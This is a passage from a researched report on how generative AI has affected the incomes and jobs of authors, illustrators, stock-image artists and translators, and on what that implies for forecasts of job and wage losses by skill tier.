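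This is suggestive evidence of crowding, but it would be stronger if the data included a year before ChatGPT and if revenue per book had not risen in 2024 before it fell. Fantasy may also have become more fashionable. But if weaker authors are more likely to take up AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, those who still write without it should be stronger on average than the 2023 group. Their revenue per book fell anyway, so a given author's revenue per book may have fallen by more than the average did.

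Both studies could be right. Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings for every kind of ebook, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured money in self-published genre fiction, where crowding is probably worst. Novels without AI, for instance, had a smaller lead over AI novels in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited.

Novels written without AI still made up 73% of the top 5% by early sales, so AI has not driven human writers from the top. But neither study compares how the incomes of bestselling and middling authors changed, so it is hard to say which tier of authors lost most.

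### What authors say they have lost

Most authors earned little from books even before chatbots. According to Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023), the Authors Guild surveyed 5,699 published authors in the US and found that the median author made $2,000 from books in 2022 and $5,000 from all writing. Full-time authors made $10,000 from books and $20,000 in all, which the Authors Guild says is about 42% less than in 2009. Almost all of that fall came before ChatGPT was released. In 2023, the Authors Guild predicted that AI-generated books would "undoubtedly" push incomes down further. Its income figures are too early to support that prediction, but later incomes can be compared with them to test it.

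In January 2024, the UK's Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors, and 787 people answered. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers believed AI would reduce their future income. The society's figures for income already lost cover other professions, including translators, 43% of whom reported a loss, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*. These figures are almost three years old, but a more recent report from UK trade associations still relied on them, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*.

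Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published UK novelists between February and May 2025. Nine in ten were with traditional publishers, so they differ greatly from the self-published novelists on Amazon. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to do so in future. The announcement omits how Collett recruited the novelists and how many declined.

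| Survey | Respondents | Already lost income to AI | Expect to lose income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild (2022 incomes) | 5,699 US authors | No figure | No figure |
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787 UK authors, translators and illustrators | 43% of translators | 65% of fiction and 57% of non-fiction writers |
| University of Cambridge, early 2025 | 258 UK novelists | 39% | 85% |
| Bernoff, 2025 | 806 freelance and small-agency writers | 40% | No figure |

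The Cambridge figures by genre also measure fears. Two thirds of all respondents, who included agents and publishing staff, considered romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. Yet Reimers and Waldfogel found that romance had one of the lowest shares of AI books among Amazon's 30 categories.

Some of the 39% had lost other work that supported their fiction, so the figure doesn't mean that two in five novelists had sold fewer novels. Collett says that many authors depend on income from freelance copywriting or translation, and that this income is rapidly disappearing because of AI. Suppose a novelist makes £6,000 a year from novels and £14,000 from copywriting. If AI halves the copywriting income, they lose 35% of their total income even if their novels sell as well as before, and they may no longer earn enough to take the time to write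 the next book.

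## What has happened to illustration and image markets?

Stock images are ready-made pictures that anyone can license. A furniture firm that wants a picture of a family on a sunny lawn can use one instead of hiring a photographer. One of the largest stock-image sites makes artists label their AI pictures, so researchers can count human and AI work separately without the kind of detection program Reimers and Waldfogel needed to find Amazon books containing AI text. Illustrators and designers also make commissioned work for individual clients, but much of the evidence on that comes from surveys.

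### Stock images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a site with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the site announced that it would admit AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. The site barred AI images of brands such as Starbucks for copyright reasons, so Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences to compare ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with brand names. The sample covers 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million images. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same study.

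| Change after the site admitted AI | Human and AI work together | Human work only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Average quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers licensed many more images than before, but fewer human-made ones. The 2025 paper defines an image's quality as its chance of selling, which a statistical model trained on pre-AI sales predicts from the image's appearance. Since the average quality of human-made images rose, Goldberg infers that weaker artists left: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave" (quoted in Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

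The artists who left were probably not all weak ones. Suppose 100 human artists have an average quality of 50, and 29 of them leave. If the others don't change their work and the average rises by 2%, to 51, those who left must have averaged about 47.6. That is only 7% below those who stayed, so unless artists on the site are all similar in quality, plenty of good ones left too. The average could also have risen because the remaining artists improved or chose subjects that sell better. Some of the missing artists may also have switched to AI instead of leaving.

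The artists who stayed probably lost sales as well. Human sales fell by almost the same percentage as the number of human artists, so the average remaining artist sold about as many new images as the average artist had before, while uploading roughly 20% more. But if the weaker sellers left, those who stayed had been selling more than average. For example, if 29 of 100 artists left after selling 5 images a month each, and the other 71 had been selling 12, a 28% fall in total human sales would leave the 71 selling about 10 each, a loss of 16%. If only the lower tier had been eliminated, the remaining artists' sales would have changed little.

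Human artists began to withdraw before the site admitted AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of active human artists fell by about 16%. Some may have left in protest or because they expected sales to fall. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports similar reactions on two Chinese sites. Artists became less active on Lofter when it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom when it banned AI art.

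In the 2025 estimates, human artists' output fell slightly less for search terms that mostly bring up pictures of people (about 17%) than for others (23%). The site requires a signed release for any recognizable person, which may be hard to get for an AI-generated face.

The study can't show what happened to fees, because the site charges the same price for every image and gives the artist a third of it. If a buyer pays $30 for ten images, the artist gets $1 for each, however good it is. A better photographer can earn more only by selling more images, and that has become harder.

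### Logo contests

In a logo contest, designers submit logos to compete for a client's prize. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2022), in *Threatened by AI*, studied a contest site that introduced an AI system for simple logos, which clients could use instead of holding a contest. Maryland Smith's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers’ Jobs* (2022), a university summary of the study, reports that the AI took a significant share of the simpler contests, which usually had lower prizes.

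Teutloff and colleagues cited this study for its losses among lower-tier designers, but some of those designers stayed and kept entering simple contests. The more capable designers who moved to complex work had already entered complex logo contests or contests for other kinds of design. A designer's tier here is based on the kind of contest they had entered before, which is only a rough guide to their skill.

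Designers with past success submitted more designs to each contest, and made them more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests, but the quality of their designs didn't change. Skill therefore seems to have helped designers adapt, though that doesn't mean the better ones earned more. Suppose AI can't do any of the work in complex contests, and ten designers share $10,000 in prizes from them, an average of $1,000 each. If five more designers move over from simple contests, the average falls to $667.

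Lysyakov and Viswanathan completed their study before ChatGPT's release, and the AI they studied made only simple logos. Later research is less encouraging for strong workers. Hui and colleagues found no sign that better image freelancers on Upwork were protected from newer tools. Some contest sites have since made rules about AI. 99designs doesn't allow AI-generated content in logo or illustration contests (*What is generative AI and how does it affect copyright?*), while 48hourslogo lets clients decide whether to allow it (*Control AI-Generated Logo Submissions*). Such rules protect designers from competitors who use AI, but a client who is happy with an AI logo doesn't need to hold a contest.

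### Anime drawings

In October 2022, NovelAI launched an image generator for anime-style pictures, and hackers leaked it within days. The leak let people in China, who had had little access to image generators, run a good one for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese site for commissioned art. They compared full-length character drawings, which NovelAI's generator did well, with screen wallpapers, which they thought it was unlikely to do well.

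Relative to wallpapers, the average price of a character drawing fell by 47%, the number of orders more than tripled and total revenue rose by 76%. (The paper gives these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but those are differences in logarithms. They can't all be percentages, since 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would bring in less money, not more.)

The average price can fall this much even if no artist charges less. If clients keep placing 100 orders at 800 yuan each, and 235 new orders come in at 260 yuan each, the average falls by 47%. Most of the actual growth came from cheap personal orders. Commercial orders, which let the client use the picture in a business, stayed fairly stable in price and number. The new customers resemble the café that could afford a good translator only after AI made the job quicker.

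Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders completed after it, so newcomers with AI had not taken over. But the study compares only two kinds of picture, so anything else that made character drawings popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. It also covers only about five months after the leak.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the same program's effect on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime-style work to attract subscribers and commissions. In November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because it could not reliably keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next. By March 2023, uploads by illustrators who had been on Pixiv before the launch had fallen about 10% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14% among illustrators who usually linked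 to sites where they sold work. Each illustration also got about 30% fewer bookmarks, so fewer people were saving work that might have led them to pay the artist.

Kim and colleagues ranked illustrators by how many pictures they had posted each month before the launch. The top 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, and the groups between them and the bottom half cut theirs by 7% to 10%. The bottom half posted 7% more. For someone who posts one picture a month, a 7% increase is one extra picture in 14 months. The ranking measures how much artists produce, so it doesn't show whether better or better-paid illustrators lost more.

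### What illustrators say they have lost

The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* covers a January 2024 Society of Authors survey in which a quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI and over a third had seen the income from their work fall in value. Illustrators were only some of the respondents, so these shares come from a fairly small group. Two years later, five UK creators' groups reported that a third of illustrators had lost commissions, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*. The two results may come from different groups of illustrators, so they don't show that losses grew.

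In Japan, the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual artists in March and April 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% had lost income to AI in the past year, mostly because companies ordered less. Commercial orders on Mihuashi held steady in early 2023, when image generators were much weaker. Companies may have become more willing to use AI since then, although the two sources cover different countries.

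Losing work to AI doesn't always mean earning less. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey of about 600 members of the UK's Association of Photographers. Most had lost work to AI in the past year and commissions were down, yet respondents' income had risen by 10%. Higher prices could explain this, since a photographer who loses two of ten jobs but charges 40% more for the rest earns 12% more. Or the survey may have missed photographers who had given up and left the association.

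Something similar could explain the findings in The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). Median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but shrinking for part-timers. Suppose five full-time illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. If the lowest earner loses clients and becomes a part-timer, the full-time median rises from $30,000 to $35,000, although nobody earns more. The part-time median may also fall if the newcomer earns less than most part-timers. The findings could also mean that the profession's lower tier is losing most, if part-timers tend to be weaker illustrators.

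Fees are harder to track. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* surveyed 403 illustrators. About 60% said AI had affected their work or income in the past year, and 12% said it had not. The median day rate in the UK was £350. Illustrators with 11 to 20 years' experience had a median of £450, only £25 more than the median for those with two to five years. There are no earlier figures to show whether this small gap is a result of pay compression. Most illustrators also don't charge by the day.

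One illustrator with 11 to 20 years' experience told Creative Boom that "no one will take on £400+ anymore". Yet about 42% of respondents had raised their rates in the past year. Some illustrators may still have enough work to ask for more, while others cut their fees to find any.

UK artists' incomes were also falling long before image generators appeared, so AI can explain at most the last part of the decline. The research centre CREATe found that visual artists' median self-employed income, adjusted for inflation, fell by 47.5% between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, an illustrator recalls cover commissions paying around £450 fifteen years ago and now gets some offers of £350.

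### One-off pictures, personal styles and long collaborations

AI has most clearly replaced human illustrators for cheap pictures that a client needs once. According to VICE, a Chinese illustrator using the pseudonym Zhang told the outlet Guokr about a client who wanted 65 sketches at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The client paid for a first draft, then cancelled the rest and used AI at 2 cents an image. At those prices, 65 images would cost about $1,150 by hand and $1.30 with AI. Zhang thought the AI work was "pretty good".

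Game companies in China also used AI to replace more expensive work. Harrison Dupré, in *AI Is Already Putting Videogame Illustrators Out of Work in China*, summarizes 2023 reporting by the news site Rest of World. The illustrator Amber Yu used to earn $430 to $1,000 for a game poster, but got mostly small jobs after some companies turned to AI. Posters take a lot of skill and time, and their high fees alone didn't protect the work. The interviews date from the early months of image generators, so they can't show how common such losses were or what has happened since.

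AI was less useful when a studio needed something specific. Rest of World found it good at anime and cyberpunk pictures, which are plentiful online, but weaker at unusual styles. Zigi Mo, who ran a studio in Chengdu, said AI could polish illustrations but couldn't come up with designs for particular needs. Some players also said they would pay less for character outfits made by AI, which gives game companies a reason to keep hiring artists.

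A recognizable style may still command a premium. HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026) describes a study of 415,906 digital paintings by 3,355 artists on a site that requires them to disclose AI use. The artist's reputation and a radically original style mattered most for a painting's value, while using AI brought no premium. However, people who buy paintings often care who made them, whereas a company that needs a picture for a brochure may not.

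AI can also copy a style once an artist has made it popular. The children's illustrator Chris Haughton got Midjourney to produce a squirrel "in the style of Chris Haughton", according to Publishers Weekly. The art director Amber Day told Creative Boom that clients now focus more on message and voice, because "styles can be replicated easier than ever". A client who only likes an illustrator's style may no longer need the illustrator, though the illustrator's name might still sell a picture book to parents.

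Long collaborations should be safer for a different reason. A picture book's characters need to look the same on every page, and the illustrator may have to redraw them several times as the author and editor change their minds. The State of Illustration survey's author thought children's publishing still looked strong. In Creative Boom's survey, the share of illustrators reporting an impact from AI, apparently a significant one, ranged from 24% in publishing to 40% in motion and animation. But publishing also includes one-off jobs such as covers, and none of these surveys had separate questions about cheap commissions, personal styles and long collaborations.

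### Is the middle disappearing?

Chen and colleagues expect a split between excellent and merely adequate work, which they call a "hollowing out of the middle". Their own experiment with illustrators did not show this split, since the scores of the finished pictures still clustered around a single peak. If they are right, the careers of mid-level illustrators would suffer but those of top illustrators would not.

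There is little sign so far that top artists have gained. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators cut back most. The human artists who stayed on the stock-image site probably sold fewer images than they used to. The illustrator Nadia Flower, who has an agent and a long career, told Creative Boom she had only two jobs in one year, and blamed the economy and algorithms as well as AI. The rise in full-time illustrators' earnings fits the prediction better, but it may have happened because those who lost work left the full-time group.

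At the bottom of the market, AI took over simple logos and cheap sketches, but on Mihuashi, cheap personal orders grew the most. Illustrators' accounts fit a fall in fees at several levels better than a loss of only the middle of the market. Beginners say clients prefer AI to paying even the minimum wage, and experienced illustrators say they have had to cut their rates. But these are individual complaints, and many illustrators have recently raised their prices.

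No study in this report compares how fees changed for cheap, mid-priced and expensive illustrators. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a survey launched in 2026, is collecting evidence on reduced fees, changing briefs and copied styles.

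## What do these markets imply for forecasts of job and wage losses?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from AI exposure, because researchers have scored almost every occupation for exposure but have hardly any data on pay by tier. A simple forecast multiplies four numbers:

N × e × u × r

Here N is the number of people in an occupation, e is the share of their work that AI could do, u is the share of that work it will actually do by the forecast date, and r is the share of the freed time that employers will use to cut jobs rather than to get more done. Suppose a country has 50,000 translators with an exposure of 60%. If u and r are both 50%, the forecast is 7,500 lost jobs. If r is 10% instead, the forecast is 1,500. Both forecasts use the same exposure score and differ only because of a guess about what employers will do.

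Many news reports leave out u and r and just count people in exposed jobs. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) cites a count of about 4.5 million in France by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank. Almost 63% of these employees are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees. The count suggests whose work may change, but not how many people will lose their jobs. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, exposure scores measure what is technically feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt AI. Scores can also be too low for occupations that displaced workers can easily enter. If translators who lose work turn to proofreading, proofreaders face more competition even if AI can do little of their own work.

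These forecasts give each occupation a single exposure score, so they treat everyone in it alike. Employment statistics may add age, sex and education, but not the quality of a person's work. Some researchers also estimate how easily people could adapt to losing their jobs, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, but they compare demographic groups and places rather than good and mediocre workers.

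### The same loss of pay, with and without job losses

Suppose 100 translators earn $5 million a year between them, and AI reduces their total income by 30%. This could happen because the bottom tier loses all its work and the others lose nothing, or because everyone's rates fall by 30% and nobody leaves.

| | Before AI | Bottom tier leaves | All rates fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier (50 people), pay each | $30,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
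| Middle tier (30 people), pay each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Top tier (20 people), pay each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Total pay | $5.0 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Translators with work | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Average pay of those with work | $50,000 | $70,000 | $35,000 |

Employment statistics would show a 50% loss in the first case and no loss in the second. Statistical offices generally count anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so a translator whose income falls by 30% still counts as employed. A forecast that 60 jobs are at risk, based on an exposure score of 60%, would look roughly right in the first case and like a false alarm in the second, although the translators lost the same amount of money in both.

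Wage statistics would reveal the second case but could mislead in the first, where average pay rises by 40% even though no translator gets a raise. An economist who saw half as many translators earning 40% more on average might conclude that AI had taken over the easy tasks and made the remaining translators more valuable, as computers did with accounting clerks.

Real losses probably combine fewer jobs with lower pay. In the early months after ChatGPT's release, writers and editors on Upwork lost 2% of their jobs but 5.2% of their earnings, so counting only jobs would have missed more than half of the loss.

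### A projection in which AI makes work easier

Some economists have built models in which people in the same occupation differ in skill. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, give each worker five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and each task a required level of each. They used a survey that has followed the careers of a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. Someone who falls one point short of a task's requirement in one skill, on a seven-point scale, is about 4.3% less productive at that task.

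In this model, AI can change a task by making everyone faster at it, doing it without a person, or lowering the skill it requires, which Althoff and Reichardt call *simplification*. If AI lowers a task's verbal requirement by one point, a worker who was one point short becomes 4.3% more productive, while a colleague who already met the requirement gains nothing. Simplification is therefore a form of output compression. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate what AI could do to each task if progress is slow, moderate or rapid.

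With moderate progress, average wages end up 28% higher than they would be without AI. The 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24%, so a ratio of 5 would become 3.8. It falls by 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Wages near the very top barely rise. Without simplification, inequality would increase slightly.

These results assume that using AI costs nothing. Surveys show that less educated workers use it less, so Althoff and Reichardt also tried a version in which adopting AI uses up between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, with the slowest learners losing the most. The 90–10 ratio then falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%, so some higher earners presumably end up worse off than without AI. The forecast of less inequality therefore depends much less on AI being free to use than the forecast of higher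 pay does.

The outlook for writers and translators is worse than average because verbal skills lose the most value. Occupations that become simpler also tend to gain workers and lose relative pay, since more people can do the job, much as in Autor and Thompson's theory.

The model leaves out several things that matter in freelance markets. It has no unemployment, so a translator who loses work always finds another occupation, at a one-time cost of about 29% of a year's pay. It also assumes that the way work is organized doesn't change. Most importantly, workers in the model are paid for everything they produce with AI's help, whereas a client who can get a free translation pays only for what the translator adds to it. The prediction that weaker workers gain most therefore depends on buyers still needing a person to do the work.

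The evidence from Upwork fits the narrowing predicted by the model better than the gains. In work exposed to AI, the lead of freelancers with strong profiles shrank, but demand for everyone fell too. However, the platform studies don't track people who leave, so a translator who quits to become a better-paid electrician counts as a loss in the platform's data, even though the model treats the move as a success.

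### Why two translators with the same exposure can fare differently

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, drop the idea that people are simply better or worse at their jobs. Workers in their model can be good at some tasks and poor at others. When AI takes over a task, they spend more time on the rest, so it matters whether AI took the task they were best at. The effect of this reshuffling on the logarithm of a worker's pay is

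e × (s_rest − s_auto)

where e is the share of the job that AI takes over, s_auto is the worker's skill at that part, and s_rest is their average skill at what remains. Suppose AI takes over drafting, which is 40% of a translator's job. One translator drafts beautifully but is weaker at checking and dealing with clients, with a skill difference of −0.5. Another has the opposite strengths, and a difference of +0.5. The effects are −0.2 and +0.2 on the logarithmic scale, so the first translator's pay falls by 18% and the second's rises by 22%. Both have an exposure of 40%. Changes in productivity and prices that affect the whole occupation come on top of this.

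Freund and Mann estimated skills for 38 groups of tasks from the same long-running survey and assumed that language models would automate a share of each group equal to its exposure score. On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain because they can concentrate on what they do best, while those in highly exposed occupations lose because AI takes over the tasks they are best at. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of those who lose can't avoid the loss by switching occupations, because AI also reduces what they could earn in the ones they would most likely move to, such as, perhaps, copywriting for a translator.

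This may explain the conflicting results about good freelancers. Ratings and badges measure how well someone did in the old mix of tasks. One top-rated copywriter may have earned the rating with quick, fluent drafts, which clients can now get for free, and another by interviewing clients' customers. A study that puts both in the top tier would average the first one's large loss with the second one's gain. No platform study has ranked freelancers separately by task, so this is a conjecture.

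Both models predict that AI will narrow pay differences, though Freund and Mann expect only a mild effect. Social skills become more valuable in Freund and Mann's model but less valuable in Althoff and Reichardt's, so the models offer little reassurance to a translator who plans to rely on good relationships with clients. Freund and Mann assume that skills never change. In both models everyone has a job, so neither can produce lower-tier elimination in the sense of people left without any paid work.

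### Do the freelance results carry over to employees?

The furniture firm can stop ordering translations at any time. If it employed a translator instead, it would have to dismiss someone who probably also answers German customers' emails, and it would be unlikely to cut their salary by 30%. We should therefore expect AI to affect employees more slowly than freelancers and less through pay cuts, and the data mostly support this.

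The best evidence on employees' pay comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including journalism and marketing. By December 2024, the pay and hours of workers who used chatbots had changed no differently from those of similar workers who didn't. The data rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result also holds for daily users and for each of the 11 occupations.

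But a comparison between users and non-users can miss a loss that affects both. If free AI copy made every marketer's work worth 10% less, users and non-users would both lose 10%, and the difference between them would be zero. The platform studies compare exposed with unexposed occupations, so they can detect such a loss. The Danish data also end two years ago, when AI was much weaker.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of these workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). Older workers show no comparable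 gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay barely changed, though the records don't include bonuses.

The paper doesn't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18% to 9%. This may mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI replaces what people learn in college. Exposed occupations also boomed in 2020, and part of their later decline reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data showed a gap of 13%, but a large national survey showed a gap of about 2%, which could be chance.

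Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation. One rival explanation is rising interest rates, which began to slow hiring months before ChatGPT's release. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the estimate hardly changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. In Denmark, early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is hard to explain if those workplaces were replacing beginners with AI.

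In France, permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 report for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment at firms that use AI heavily looks much like that at other firms, partly because fewer people are leaving their jobs. If a firm of 100 people used to lose and replace 15 a year and now loses and replaces 10, it still employs 100 but offers a third fewer openings.

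Canada's results are more reassuring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette warn that the pandemic, demographic changes and trade tensions may have affected the figures. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada sees no broad change in the labour market, but suggests that jobs in the most exposed occupations may be harder to get than in 2019.

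The freelance results apply only partly to employees. Employees in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept their jobs and pay, while freelancers have lost contracts and income. But an applicant for a first job is in much the same position as a freelancer, because the employer can turn them down without dismissing anyone. That may be why the losses among employees, if AI caused them, appear mainly in hiring.

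Freelance work is also remote, unlike most employment. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate, and links this to a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs. In the US payroll data, however, greater exposure to AI is associated with lower youth employment even in occupations that people can't do from home.

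### Is age a fair stand-in for quality?

The US results don't establish lower-tier elimination, because falling employment among the young reflects who hasn't been hired yet, which has little to do with who does the worst work. Suppose an agency with ten copywriters finds that nine can now do the work. It waits until someone retires and doesn't hire a replacement. The weakest of the nine keeps their job, and the person who loses out is an applicant in their twenties who might have become the best writer in the office.

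The safety of older workers does not show that good workers are safe. If weak 45-year-olds lost jobs and strong ones gained as many, total employment in that age group would stay the same. Age also predicts little in freelance work, where clients can drop a veteran as easily as a beginner. Experienced translators on one platform lost a larger share of their jobs than inexperienced ones.

Age may still reflect a real difference in what people know. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from books and courses, and complements *tacit knowledge*, which comes from practice. A new translator knows grammar and terminology, while an experienced one also knows which clients will complain about a loose translation. In the payroll data, occupations that rely more on codified knowledge had slower growth in entry-level jobs, but the link disappears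 after controlling for education. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, so a few years' experience may protect people less there.

A better test would rank people of the same age. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports one such result for US firms that adopted AI, where cuts in junior hiring hit mid-tier graduates hardest. This looks more like a loss of the middle than of the lowest tier, although a graduate's tier is also only a rough guide to the quality of their work.

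### Where will future experts come from?

If beginners' work disappears, the effect on the number of experts will take years to appear. Suppose a country has 1,000 expert translators, each of whom trains for ten years and then works as an expert for 25. Each year, 40 retire and 40 finish training. If 19% fewer people start training each year from now on, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for ten years because those already in training keep finishing, so a five-year forecast would show no loss. After that, only about 32 new experts arrive each year, and the total falls to 810 over the next 25 years.

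People who get hired may also learn less. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers improve by doing tasks slightly too hard for them. Simplification makes those tasks easier, so people are more productive today but end up less skilled. The loss of learning outweighs the direct benefit, so simplification on its own lowers average wages by about 3%. This matters for translation, where newcomers already have trouble finding work they can learn from.

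A shortage of experts would normally raise their pay and attract new people, but training one takes ten years. An agency that pays to train a translator also risks losing them to a competitor. Still, AI might teach beginners some of what they used to learn from easy jobs. The customer support agents who had followed an AI system's suggestions kept part of their improvement when the system broke down. And a country with 810 experts won't have a shortage if AI has by then reduced the need to 500.

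### A tier that is safe this year may not be safe next year

A forecast by tier also depends on how good free AI will be. Suppose the bottom, middle and top tiers of the 100 translators score 45, 60 and 85 for quality, and clients will pay a liveable price only for work that scores at least 15 points higher than the free AI's.

| Quality of free AI | Score a translator needs | Translators still worth hiring |
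|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 100 |
| 30 | 45 | 100 |
| 40 | 55 | 50 |
| 50 | 65 | 20 |
| 75 | 90 | 0 |

Conclusions that fit the job losses so far can still be wrong as forecasts. When AI improves from 25 to 30, no translators lose work, so a researcher might conclude that AI doesn't threaten them. At 40, half have lost their work, and AI seems to eliminate only the lower tier. At 50, the middle tier has lost its work too. In a real profession, quality varies smoothly within tiers, so the losses would be less sudden, but when they sped up would still depend on how many people were just above the floor.

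The best AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year, so even the newest studies of jobs mostly describe the effects of models much weaker than today's.

Rising exposure to AI can also turn gains into losses. In Freund and Mann's model, an occupation might gain while AI does a small part of the work and lose once it does most of it. Qiao and colleagues describe a similar turning point for freelancers. An occupation that has benefited from AI so far may therefore be closer to the turning point rather than safer, and a forecast that extends the current trend would miss the reversal.

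### Could growing demand and slow organizations prevent the losses?

AI can also create work for people. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes two opposing effects. AI replaces some workers but makes others more productive, which can lead firms to hire more of them. The Treasury concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

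Forecasts of job and wage losses depend heavily on how much sales rise when prices fall. Althoff and Reichardt assume an elasticity of 1.57 in the main version of their model, so a 10% fall in the price of an occupation's output raises sales by about 18% and total spending on it by 6%. They also tried an elasticity of 0.9 between occupations in the same industry. The same price cut then raises sales by only 10%, and spending falls slightly. The effect on inequality was similar in both versions, but the difference could determine whether people in a particular occupation have enough work.

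Radiology is the best-known case of a wrong forecast. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Althoff and Reichardt report that the number of US radiologists instead grew by 23% between 2016 and 2024, compared with 10% for all workers. Their pay rose by 30%, less than the average of 37%. A forecast of job numbers alone would have missed this relative decline in pay.

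Growing demand helps human workers only if buyers still want a person to do part of the job. Hospitals that use AI to read scans still need radiologists, but a furniture firm can use a free translation without a translator. When the price of translation falls to zero, people will translate much more, but chatbots may do all the extra work. Growing demand helped artists on Mihuashi, where orders for character drawings more than tripled, but it didn't help translators on the freelance platforms.

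Another reason to expect smaller losses is that organizations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on the pace of human and organizational change. This fits the evidence from Denmark well. Many employers there had encouraged chatbot use, and some workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, but pay and hours had not changed. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

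However, those firms didn't expect to cut their prices much. If AI lowers costs but not prices, customers have no reason to buy more, and the extra demand that was supposed to save jobs won't appear. Slow organizational change also protects employees more than it protects freelancers. A company may need years to redesign a department around AI, but it can stop hiring a freelance copywriter for its blog without reorganizing anything.

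### What a forecast by tier would need to measure

The simple forecast with four numbers could in principle use a different u and r for each tier. To estimate them, researchers would need data that hardly anyone collects now:

- The quality of each person's work before they started using AI, as judged by experts who don't know whose work it is. Age, price and ratings all change for other reasons.
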